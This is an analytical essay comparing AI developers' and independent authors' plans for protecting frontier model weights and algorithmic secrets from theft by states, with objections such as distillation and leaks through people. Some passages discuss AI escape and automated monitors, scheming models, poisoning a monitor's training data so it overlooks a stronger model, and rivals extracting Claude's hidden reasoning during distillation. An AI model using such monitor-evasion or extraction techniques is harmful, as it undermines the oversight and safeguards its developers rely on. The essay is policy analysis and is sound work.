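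The second sign could come very late. Three months at five times the 2024 pace equal 15 months of progress at that pace, and the weights might have only High protection throughout those three months. The first sign might appear sooner, and OpenAI says it will begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Once a model is Critical, the safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well as before release. This requirement is stricter on paper than Google DeepMind's recommendation, but OpenAI hasn't said whom the safeguards must keep out.

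Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI can lower its own requirements because of a competitor, but under narrower conditions. It must be able to confirm rigorously that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. For safeguards against theft, this would be hard to confirm because, as Stein-Perlman points out, a company can't simply demonstrate its level of security even if it wants to.

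### What OpenAI did when Astra became Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's model Astra was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and on 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

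According to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. From 7 August, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. A significant number of these workloads were still paused on 18 August while engineers moved them to more secure environments, giving priority to safety and alignment research. OpenAI did not start its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

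These pauses delayed OpenAI's research at considerable cost, so the company evidently takes the threshold seriously. Most of the new controls, however, are meant to stop a model from escaping rather than to prevent theft. OpenAI isolated the code that models write and restricted riskier workloads' access to the internet. It also added automated monitors to detect unauthorised behaviour, which use roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads they monitor.

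Some of this would also hinder a thief, because stolen weights have to leave through the same networks. In November, OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it wrote that frontier models should train without live internet access and described perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. This is a step towards the isolated network in RAND's SL5 benchmark. But a network that keeps a model in may still be open to the people who work on it, and a state could recruit one of them or tamper with the hardware.

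OpenAI also strengthened the protection of the weights themselves. On 7 August it included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" in its list of measures. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions encryption and enhanced access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. Neither passage gives a security level or names an attacker. Encryption helps against someone who copies a stored file, but ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the right machine may be able to get around it.

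*Path to Astra* does not discuss weight theft. OpenAI says Astra could cause severe cyber harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised actions. The first case could in principle include someone with a stolen copy, but OpenAI's safeguards against misuse are all designed for a model that OpenAI itself runs. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of them in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect abuse and applies stricter limits to higher-risk accounts. A thief could get around all of these safeguards, and would also have the advanced cyber abilities that OpenAI makes available only to a small group of testers.

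A state that stole Astra could use it to try to steal the next model. In 2025 OpenAI listed its own infrastructure among the systems that someone might hack with a Critical model.

It is hard to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It does not appear to have stopped all work on Astra, because smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and the large run resumed four days before OpenAI declared the model Critical. OpenAI could reply that it specified the necessary controls during the pauses and let each workload resume once that workload met them. OpenAI had never promised to publish its standard for Critical models, but it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It then designated Astra under the 2025 version. Outsiders therefore have no written standard to compare Astra's protection against, and OpenAI could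 adopt one too weak to stop a state and still not break any promise.

On 18 August OpenAI said that it would change the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes this as a rewrite of OpenAI's core security document. OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework by the time of its November post, which described several changes in practice. Models now need a safety review before they move from research to internal use and from there to release, and OpenAI had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

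### When a developer publishes its weights

Meta and xAI have published the weights of some of their models, including Meta's Llama series and earlier versions of xAI's Grok. Promises about theft don't matter for these models because anyone can download them, so the first question for either company is which capabilities would make it keep a model private.

A developer that plans to publish its model weights still needs security. It holds the weights privately until release, and if testing shows that a model is too dangerous to publish, it needs strong protection immediately. It may not have built that protection if it expected to publish the model. Its training methods can also remain secret after it releases the weights. If it discovers a dangerous capability after publication, it can't recall the copies.

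OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a change in deployment, which can require a new assessment. Before the release, its evaluators may train the model further to see what an outsider could turn it into. Google DeepMind accepts publication as one reason for going below a recommended security level. It also considers higher security less useful for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker protection. If Meta or xAI published a model close to the frontier, Google DeepMind could therefore decide that its own comparable model needs less protection than it recommends.

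In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve developers that had published frontier AI safety policies. How Meta and xAI guard their private models is a separate question from what they publish. The comparison below covers only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

### The 2025 survey and what has changed since

Stein-Perlman's survey covered the same three companies. He concluded that they planned "just SL3-4 security for powerful AI", which he considered very inadequate. He argued that if others can immediately steal a model that greatly accelerates AI research, its developer can't prioritize safety without falling behind.

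Stein-Perlman expected SL5 to be appropriate once AI was as useful to a company as having its employees work ten times faster. He estimated that this would make overall AI progress only about three times faster, because progress also depends on computing power. OpenAI's Critical threshold is five times the 2024 pace of progress, so unless a superhuman research agent came first, OpenAI could pass the point where he expected SL5 to be appropriate with only its High controls in place.

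On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare to switch to SL5 quickly, rather than adopt it straight away, because he thought reaching it in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. He suggested starting with the work that AI would not soon speed up. He said his views on cost and timing were impressions from conversations with security specialists.

His descriptions of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are now out of date. Anthropic had promised ASL-4 protection against states. He didn't find that promise credible without a more detailed plan, and Anthropic has since withdrawn it. Google DeepMind has raised its lowest level from SL2 to SL2+, while its highest is still SL4. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework apparently hasn't changed, but OpenAI has now released a model of the kind for which it had no written standard.

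Stein-Perlman also predicted that the companies would probably not follow their policies. So far the results are mixed. Anthropic replaced its policy before declaring that any model needed ASL-4 security. OpenAI paused work because of its Critical threshold, but without publishing a Critical standard.

He also asked companies to state what security would be appropriate if they did not have to compete, and to admit when they fell short of it. Anthropic now makes such a statement in its recommendations to the industry, and Google DeepMind comes close to making one. Both name SL4, but he had expected SL5.

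The table compares the three companies' current terms. For Google DeepMind's SL3 and SL4, the attacker listed is from RAND's definition of each level.

| Developer | Capability that triggers the terms | Attacker | Level | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helps expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced attackers | Roughly SL4 for the industry; at least ASL-3 in its own plan | SL4 is only a recommendation |
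| Anthropic | Dramatically accelerates AI research | Teams backed by top-tier states, and insiders with the highest access | Roughly SL4 for the industry; no level in its own plan | A recommendation; Anthropic must delay its own work only in certain cases, such as a clear lead |
| Google DeepMind | Gives severe help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | SL2+ | A recommendation; less is acceptable if it matches the security of similar models |
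| Google DeepMind | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | Criminal groups and insiders | SL3 | As above |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automates any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | States on standard operations | SL4 | As above, and the whole field must adopt it |
| OpenAI | High capability in biology and chemistry, cyber or self-improvement | "External and internal adversaries" | OpenAI's own controls, with no RAND level | Required, but OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker |
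| OpenAI | Critical capability in any of the three | Malicious actors inside or outside the company | No published standard | Development halts until OpenAI specifies a standard; same exception for competitors |

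## Independent plans that require protection against nation states

Plans for advanced AI written outside the AI companies tend to put protection against theft among their top priorities. They require SL4 or, more often, SL5 by about the time AI systems can do the work of a developer's best researchers, and they make no exception for a developer whose competitors are less secure. The plans appeared as blog posts, a talk, a long essay and an online comment, mostly between early 2024 and early 2025. None of them is binding, and the people who wrote them would not have to pay for SL5.

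### SL4 as a minimum, and Brass's reply

Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, set the lowest of these requirements. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined a company that expects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) by 2027 and will follow any plan that delays it by no more than three months. He wrote that two conditions must hold "at a minimum or the default scenario is catastrophic". The company must protect its weights and secrets at SL4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher, and the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be successfully scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers.

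Hobbhahn includes the security condition because other safety work depends on it. A developer may spend months making a model trustworthy and building monitors around it, but if a thief takes the weights, or the model copies itself out, nobody can make sure that whoever runs the copy uses any of that work. He also wants to stop an intruder from retraining the model on the developer's own computers, which would cause the same problem even if the weights never left them. When a commenter objected that things might still go well without SL4, Hobbhahn agreed that he should have called the risk clearly higher than he would accept, instead of predicting catastrophe.

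He pictured one project or a few, almost certainly in the United States, using the first human-level AI to do a century's worth of safety research in less than a year, under the protection of the American government and military. In the same post, however, he assumed no major changes in governance. Both assumptions can hold if the military steps in without new laws or treaties, but the plan then relies on a government decision that no company controls.

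Asher Brass replied that SL4 was not good enough for this future, because a top-priority effort by a leading cyber power would still succeed. Hobbhahn's plan, like many others, relies on the United States keeping its lead and using it responsibly. A theft would put at least one more project at the frontier, run by a state that has not agreed to any of the plan's precautions.

RAND's definitions support Brass, and he and Hobbhahn agreed that companies probably couldn't reach SL5 within two or three years. Hobbhahn concluded that companies would have to choose the most important measures. Brass thought this didn't settle the main question, because a plan must either explain how to reach SL5 anyway or still work after the theft. He suggested heavy government investment, or an international project that the rival states would join. A third option is for developers to use their best models for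 defence before attackers have anything as good. Brass was sceptical of this because he didn't see companies using their own models nearly enough.

SL4 could still be worth having in a plan that can tolerate one theft but not ten. *Implications of the AI security gap* (2025), an essay by another member of Apollo Research, argues that the leading cyber powers don't want terrorists to have AGI either, so they might keep a stolen model to themselves. If they did, keeping everyone else out would reduce the number of people who can misuse the model. But that wouldn't be enough for Hobbhahn's plan, which also needs the leader to stay ahead.

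### What SL5 means in numbers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, stated the stricter requirement most precisely in a comment on another researcher's plan. He thinks a developer needs SL5 for its weights once AI makes AI research ten times faster. Soon afterwards, it would need the same protection for its algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised internal use of the model, such as a foreign state using it to design weapons on the developer's own computers.

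By SL5 he means that a top-priority Chinese effort, one of the three or so cyber operations that China prioritizes most in a year, would fail to steal the weights within two years with a probability of 80 to 90%. If the risk is the same in both years, the yearly chance of keeping the weights is the square root of the two-year chance:

- √0.80 ≈ 0.894, a yearly risk of theft of about 11%
- √0.90 ≈ 0.949, a yearly risk of theft of about 5%

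One of the strictest independent plans still allows a 5 to 11% risk each year that a single state steals the weights. At that rate, the chance of losing them over five years would be between 23% and 43%. This would be a poor standard for a secret that has to last for decades, but it may be reasonable for a model that is critical for a year or two. Greenblatt also thought a developer might need more than SL5 shortly afterwards, because a state could make a bigger effort than any in the past.

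His trigger is ambiguous, because "ten times faster" can refer to progress in AI software or only to the labour that goes into it. Greenblatt allowed that if it refers only to labour, and something else holds progress back, full protection against states might not be the most important thing, but he would still want SL5. Stein-Perlman placed the need for SL5 at nearly the same point.

Papers attach different probabilities to the label "SL5". *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines each of its levels as a 95% chance of defeating a given class of attacker who is trying to steal the weights in under two months. If a state began a new attempt every two months and the attempts were independent, a developer at the highest level would have about a 46% chance of losing its weights within two years (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>), compared with Greenblatt's 10 to 20%. The attempts wouldn't really be independent,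 so the true difference is probably smaller. Even so, a plan that asks only for "SL5" could be read as accepting quite different risks of theft.

### The argument the plans share

The authors don't all set out their reasoning in full, but most of it fits one argument with four premises:

1. A leading state will probably try to steal a model that can automate AI research, and ordinary company security will probably not stop it.
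2. After the theft, the leading developer can no longer afford to slow down for safety.
3. The thief can remove the model's safeguards and need not take the developer's precautions.
4. Protection against states takes so long to build that a developer who waits for the dangerous model will be too late.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, gave the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* in February 2024. He relied most on examples of past thefts to support the first premise. China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure companies that worked on it. The fighter's intellectual property had cost more than $50 billion. China also took 22 million personnel records from the American government. It could then identify some CIA employees posing as diplomats by checking which diplomats were missing from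 those records.

The owners of these secrets had strong reasons to protect them, and probably more experience doing so than an AI company has. The cases are therefore good evidence of what a determined state can do, but weaker evidence of how often states succeed, because a list of famous thefts leaves out the failures. Ladish pointed out that attacks on well-defended targets are expensive and that states have to choose among them. His case for SL5 therefore depends on his expectation that leading AI companies will be among the few targets worth the expense. He expected that states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets, but nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights.

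Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, relied most heavily on the second premise. *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), describes the scenario that worries him most, in which China steals an automated AI researcher just before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. China then uses it to start its own rapid improvement, even if it had been far behind. An American lead of one or two years would have left time to delay for safety research, while a lead of one or two months would force both sides to race.

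This premise holds only if the developer has a lead that theft can destroy. *Implications of the AI security gap* expects several Chinese and Western groups to reach AGI within a year of the first anyway, though partly with the help of stolen models and ideas. If that's right, perfect security would give the leader months rather than years. Amodei has similarly remarked that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The premise is therefore much stronger when applied to a foreign state that is well behind than to the developer's domestic competitors.

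The third premise is central to Hobbhahn's plan and important in Ladish's. Ladish's organisation, Palisade Research, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, though he admitted that the model was not very capable. He added that the people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be the most careful ones. Many plans for using AI to do safety research, such as OpenAI's former superalignment plan, depend on the developer being cautious enough not to use the same AI to make itself more powerful, which a thief under pressure might well do.

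The estimates behind the fourth premise vary a good deal. Ladish cited RAND's suggestion that some of the research for SL5 could take five years. Aschenbrenner expected "many years", because protecting weights would need new hardware and differently designed data centres. Dean forecast that getting from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months with a top-priority government effort. *Implications of the AI security gap* adds that staff also need time to learn to work under the new rules. Even at Dean's pace, a developer would have to start well before its systems automate AI research.

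### What the argument leaves open

These premises support having the protection in time, but they don't show that a developer should stop if the protection is late, because that also depends on whether waiting is safer than going ahead.

Aschenbrenner says that a developer whose security isn't ready can go ahead and hand the technology to China, or wait and perhaps lose its lead, but he doesn't say which it should do. Hobbhahn assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing, and his imaginary company will accept only three months' delay. Reaching the deadline with SL3 protection would break his minimum condition, but his plan doesn't include a pause long enough to fix the problem. *Implications of the AI security gap* comes closest to telling companies not to continue. If a company doesn't expect the government to step in, the paper urges it to consider that an insecure AGI would do far more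 harm than good.

Developers have sometimes been stricter about what happens when safeguards are missing. Anthropic's 2025 policy and OpenAI's current one both include a promise to stop work if required safeguards are not in place. The independent plans require much stronger protection but include less about what happens when a developer fails to provide it.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, illustrates the argument with a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that has raised its security to SL3. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, a model that has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The American government has just imposed stricter security requirements, but too late to prevent the theft.

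The attackers use an insider's administrator credentials and extract encryption keys from the hardware meant to keep the weights secret. About 25 servers then each leak around 4% of the model, or roughly 100 gigabytes, at no more than one gigabyte per second. The active operation takes less than two hours.

The figures are at least consistent with each other. If all 25 servers sent their pieces at once, they would use about a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity, which somebody might notice. Sending the pieces one after another would take about 42 minutes. A cap on outgoing data matters because the thieves in the story need that speed.

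"AI 2027" is a scenario, not evidence that a state will steal an AI model. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not making a recommendation. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. The scenario therefore sets no security requirement, although readers can take it as an argument for one.

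Dean's *Security Forecast* supplements the scenario and gives the reasoning behind its security levels. It draws partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, who largely agreed on whether a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Dean takes their answers as a sign that companies are far from protected against states. The polls are better evidence than the scenario, but people who attend workshops on AI security may be more worried than others in their profession.

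### Weights or secrets first

Aschenbrenner wants to protect algorithmic secrets years before weights. He argues that GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much in 2024, while American companies were already developing the methods for building AGI.

He estimates that better algorithms make training about 3.2 times as efficient each year. Two years of secret progress would therefore be worth ten times as much computing power, and four years a hundred times as much. By comparison, he thinks American limits on chip exports perhaps triple the cost of computing for Chinese companies. His calculation gives an upper estimate of what secrecy is worth, because a rival might find the same methods independently.

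Theft of this kind can be simple. According to a US indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, a Google employee copied text from the company's AI source files into Apple Notes, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Google didn't notice at the time.

Hobbhahn wants secrets protected by the same deadline as weights, and Greenblatt slightly later. Ladish mostly discusses weights. Dean thinks secrets are much harder to protect than weights and doesn't expect them to have the highest level of protection before 2028, even if the government helps. He defines a successful theft of secrets as taking one kilobyte of the month's most important ideas, compared with two terabytes for the weights. Dean says stealing the secrets needs about a million times less bandwidth, but his figures imply two billion times less. A cap on outgoing data that would delay a theft of weights for months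 would not stop a thief from taking a kilobyte.

The main defence is to tell fewer people. Aschenbrenner thinks that probably only dozens of people at a company need the details of a given breakthrough, and points out that trading firms keep secrets that are just as easy to carry away. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of American employees with privileged access were spying for the other side at the start of his forecast, roughly the rate in the Manhattan Project. At that rate, the chance of at least one spy would be about 63% among 200 employees with access and about 22% among 50. This treats each employee as an independent risk, but a state would presumably try harder to recruit the few who remain.

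If Aschenbrenner is right about the order, a developer that secures its weights just before automating AI research will have protected the less urgent target. That would also be a problem for plans with a single deadline, including Hobbhahn's.

Neither kind of secrecy prevents sabotage. Brass found poisoned training data a bit scarier than theft of the weights. *Implications of the AI security gap* points out that even models on an isolated network need large amounts of data from outside. An attacker could poison the data used to train a monitoring model so that the monitor overlooks what a more powerful model is doing.

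### Company or government

Nearly all these authors think that a company can't provide this protection alone. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10% would more or less take a government project. Aschenbrenner takes this to mean data centres guarded like secure military bases, isolated networks for both training and running models, intense vetting of staff, and constant test attacks by the NSA or a similar agency.

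He allows companies to reach this level of protection in stages. In 2024 he doubted that China was yet making its most extreme efforts, so American security "only" had to stay ahead of China's actual efforts. But a defender can't easily observe those efforts, especially since successful thefts may go unnoticed.

Ladish prefers a partnership between companies and governments. He thinks technology companies have the best defenders and governments have the best attackers. A company needs those attackers to find out whether it has reached SL5, because an ordinary testing firm can't legally place spies among the company's staff or compromise its suppliers. Governments can also provide armed guards and screen employees more thoroughly. But Ladish notes that agencies such as the NSA have been hacked too, and he worries about a government having exclusive control of such a powerful technology.

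*Implications of the AI security gap* goes further, predicting that AGI will spread widely, probably with catastrophic results, unless the American government starts its own project or partners with one company and stops the others. Most participants in Dean's workshops also thought SL5 would probably need government help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's similar conclusion in a discussion of how the state might take more control of AI development.

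This complicates the comparison with developer plans, because if a company can't reach SL5 alone, it can't honestly promise to do so. It could still promise not to automate AI research until a government had helped it reach SL5.

| Author | Level | Deadline | What to protect | Who should provide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | SL4 or higher | AI can replace a top researcher | Weights and secrets | The developer, with American government protection |
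| Greenblatt | SL5, perhaps more soon afterwards | AI makes AI research ten times faster | Weights, then secrets and internal use | Not specified |
| Aschenbrenner | Protection against a top-priority Chinese effort, in effect SL5 | Secrets immediately, weights by AGI | Weights and secrets | Companies at first, then government |
| Ladish | SL5 | Before AGI, with no exact threshold | Mainly weights | A public-private partnership |
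| *Implications of the AI security gap* | SL5 | Before AGI | Weights, and models against sabotage | Most likely the American government with one company |

The deadlines differ, but all fall at or before roughly the point where AI does most of a research staff's work. In 2024 they could seem remote. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Anthropic's announcement that it has met its threshold for automated AI research makes Aschenbrenner's date harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove him right.

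### A plan that tries to end the race

In July 2026 some of the same people proposed a different approach in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). This time the scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. According to Tremlett (2026), Greenblatt, Dean and Kokotajlo were among those who wrote *AI 2040*.

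Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, in which both countries regulate frontier AI so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners and racing ahead. Such a deal would mainly weaken the second premise of the argument for security. If China accepted the same limits, a stolen model would give it less reason to race, and the American developer could keep its time for safety research. The deal would be less useful against a thief outside it or a participant that secretly broke it.

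Plan A also seems to conflict with Aschenbrenner's wish to lock down research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. A developer can open its work to inspectors and still keep thieves out, but each additional inspector or company gives states another way to get in. How much security the deal needs therefore depends on what developers must reveal, and to whom. Openness about methods could help if it let each side check that the other was keeping to the limits, but publishing the weights would also give them to everyone outside the deal.

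## Objections to making theft protection a precondition

Critics of the independent plans' security requirement argue that nobody can provide such protection, that rivals catch up without stealing weights, that research methods leak anyway, and that heavy secrecy has its own dangers. These objections don't all have the same target, so someone can think SL5 is unachievable and still want SL4, or want the strongest possible security without making research wait for it.

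### Nobody can meet the standard

An online commenter, jbash, who used to work in formal security, told Greenblatt that no measures, including those RAND describes, would give his 80 to 90% chance of keeping the weights from being stolen for two years. At first jbash thought Greenblatt meant a theft that was one of the whole Chinese state's main goals. After Greenblatt corrected this, jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file for that long while it was in use, as the weights must be for the model to run.

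jbash also doubted that any company would adopt the isolated networks and supply chain controls on RAND's list. In jbash's experience, organisations that ask for very high assurance refuse the only measure that would provide it, then adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. jbash saw the start of this in RAND's own wording, which calls for a "completely isolated" network and for strict limits on its external connections.

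Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks a promise that can't be kept also does harm. He says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they couldn't keep out state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 requirement before it had to meet it. Anthropic did so in February 2026. By his account, people who wanted the United States to beat China to powerful AI had dismissed his warning that China would steal the weights, because Anthropic had committed to preventing that. If so, the promise made racing look safer than it was. His evidence is his memory of these conversations.

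Some people who share this pessimism still want a good deal of security. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider it implausible that a company could keep out a superpower, and ask instead for protection against terrorists and insiders.

One reply is that security below Greenblatt's standard can still be worth a lot. In an invented example, better security cuts the yearly risk of theft from 90% to 50%. The chance of keeping the weights for two years then rises from 1% to 25%, which is far below 80% but might decide who has the model at a critical moment. An ambitious promise can also improve security. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky now has a better sense of how hard it is to stop the strongest attackers, but he credits the old policy with a company-wide push for ASL-3 security, especially limits on outgoing data.

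The better reply is that an impossible standard can still be a sensible precondition. jbash claimed that nothing would work "short of just not creating the target", and a rule against building a model until its developer can protect it would keep the target from being created. If protection is impossible, the rule amounts to a ban. People who want SL5 as a precondition should say whether they would accept a ban, and those who wouldn't should ask for a lower level.

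This objection therefore counts mainly against promising SL5. Habryka's version also counts against a company that promises SL4 but doesn't say what drastic measures it will take to get there. Neither critic tried to work out in detail how much protection is technically feasible.

### Rivals catch up without theft

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers. It gave totals for five of them, including 151 million exchanges for Alibaba, each consisting of a request and Claude's response.

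| Developer | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

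The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages are a fairer comparison. These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and they concern its commercial rivals.

The campaigns mostly targeted Claude's reasoning, which is more useful for training than its final answers. Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba then trained its Qwen models on the transcripts. Claude normally returns only a coded reference to its full reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session.

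Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of overall capability, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If rivals will have an equivalent model in four months, a developer that waits a year for better security gives up its lead and does very little to keep the capability from others.

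The true gap may be larger than four months. According to *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open models trailed by about seven months. The gap doesn't seem to be closing, either. Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025. These comparisons leave out models that developers use internally but haven't released, but a rival may also have a private model that is better than anything it publishes.

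#### What stolen weights add

A company that distils a model needs access to it, a model of its own to train and the computing power to train it. The resulting imitation may lack some of the original's abilities, whereas a thief gets the original with all of them.

The difference matters most for models that a developer doesn't sell. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up after safeguards degraded the results. It switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A developer that uses a model only for its own research can prevent distillation almost completely, which leaves theft as the main way to get the model.

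Withholding the best model doesn't remove all the danger. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a leading model's general reasoning into a copy can help the copy gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about either. The original's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

Stolen weights can also speed up the thief's own AI research. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* argues that models somewhat better than an entry-level researcher could seriously accelerate AI research, because they are fast, cheap and superhuman at some narrow tasks.

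#### Whether automation would change the lag

Automated research could widen the gap in capability even if the lag stayed at four months. Suppose a rival is four months behind when the leader's systems double the pace of progress. The rival reaches the same point four months later and only then speeds up. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken eight months at the old pace, so the gap in capability has doubled. If automation multiplied the pace by five, the gap would be equivalent to 20 months at the old pace. A thief who took the model on the first day could speed up at almost the same time as the leader, given enough computing power to use it well.

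The lag could also shrink. If computing power limits progress more than research labour does, automation will give the leader a smaller advantage. And if the leader sells access to its best model, rivals can use that model in their own research. Anthropic says Alibaba has already used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments, model-building infrastructure and new model architectures.

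This is a good objection to making security, whether SL4 or SL5, a precondition for models that a developer sells while its rivals are a few months behind. It is much weaker for a model that automates research inside the company, the kind the independent plans mainly address, because theft would give rivals what they cannot easily get by distillation.

### Research methods leak through people

Even perfect protection of the weights may not preserve a lead if rivals learn how to train an equivalent model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. This makes training about 2.8 times as efficient each year (2<sup>12/8</sup>), slightly less than Aschenbrenner's estimate.

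Some of the most valuable methods are also among the easiest to pass on. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party could reveal an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. They considered human intelligence (information gathered from people, including employees who reveal something by accident) the highest-priority threat. They also thought that even a hobbyist could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees. So a developer could build an isolated network at great expense and still lose its main advantage through a researcher's conversation at a conference.

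Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless say that the problem "is not intractable". They mainly propose compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. Their security levels for protecting methods add to RAND's measures for protecting weights and become much stricter from level 3 upwards.

| Level for methods | Examples of added measures | Effect on work |
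|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring of important devices, private internal AI systems for testing | Minimal |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, secure communication, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Encryption between compartments, access only in pairs or teams, soundproof and shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel | Likely to reshape the organisation |
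| 5 | Completely isolated networks, government-style clearances, no remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment, living quarters on site | Severe, with years of preparation |

A precondition based on SL5 would need a stronger claim than RAND makes. "Not intractable" means developers can substantially reduce the risk, and the same report says isolating methods completely may be infeasible. At level 4, developers would still struggle to detect an employee planted by a state, although compartments would limit what that person could learn. The 20 experts RAND consulted also disagreed about the strictest measures. Those from traditional cybersecurity were more sceptical of shielded rooms and similar physical protections, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential against states.

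There are better reasons to doubt that leaks make theft protection pointless. Weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them, so a developer that wants to protect its methods must also protect its weights. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is also harder to steal than a trick that fits in a sentence, and some discoveries are valuable for only a few weeks before others make them independently.

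Automation might make methods easier to protect. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know the newest ideas, and a method that exists only on a few servers can be guarded much like weights. But an AI system that reads every team's work weakens the separation between teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access may reveal information to staff who aren't allowed to see it. At level 4, they would ban AI coding assistants that run outside the developer's own systems. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

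The ease of leaks is a strong argument against a precondition that mentions only weights, and against expecting methods to be protected at SL5 by the same date, but it is a poor argument against protecting weights from states.

### Secrecy has dangers of its own

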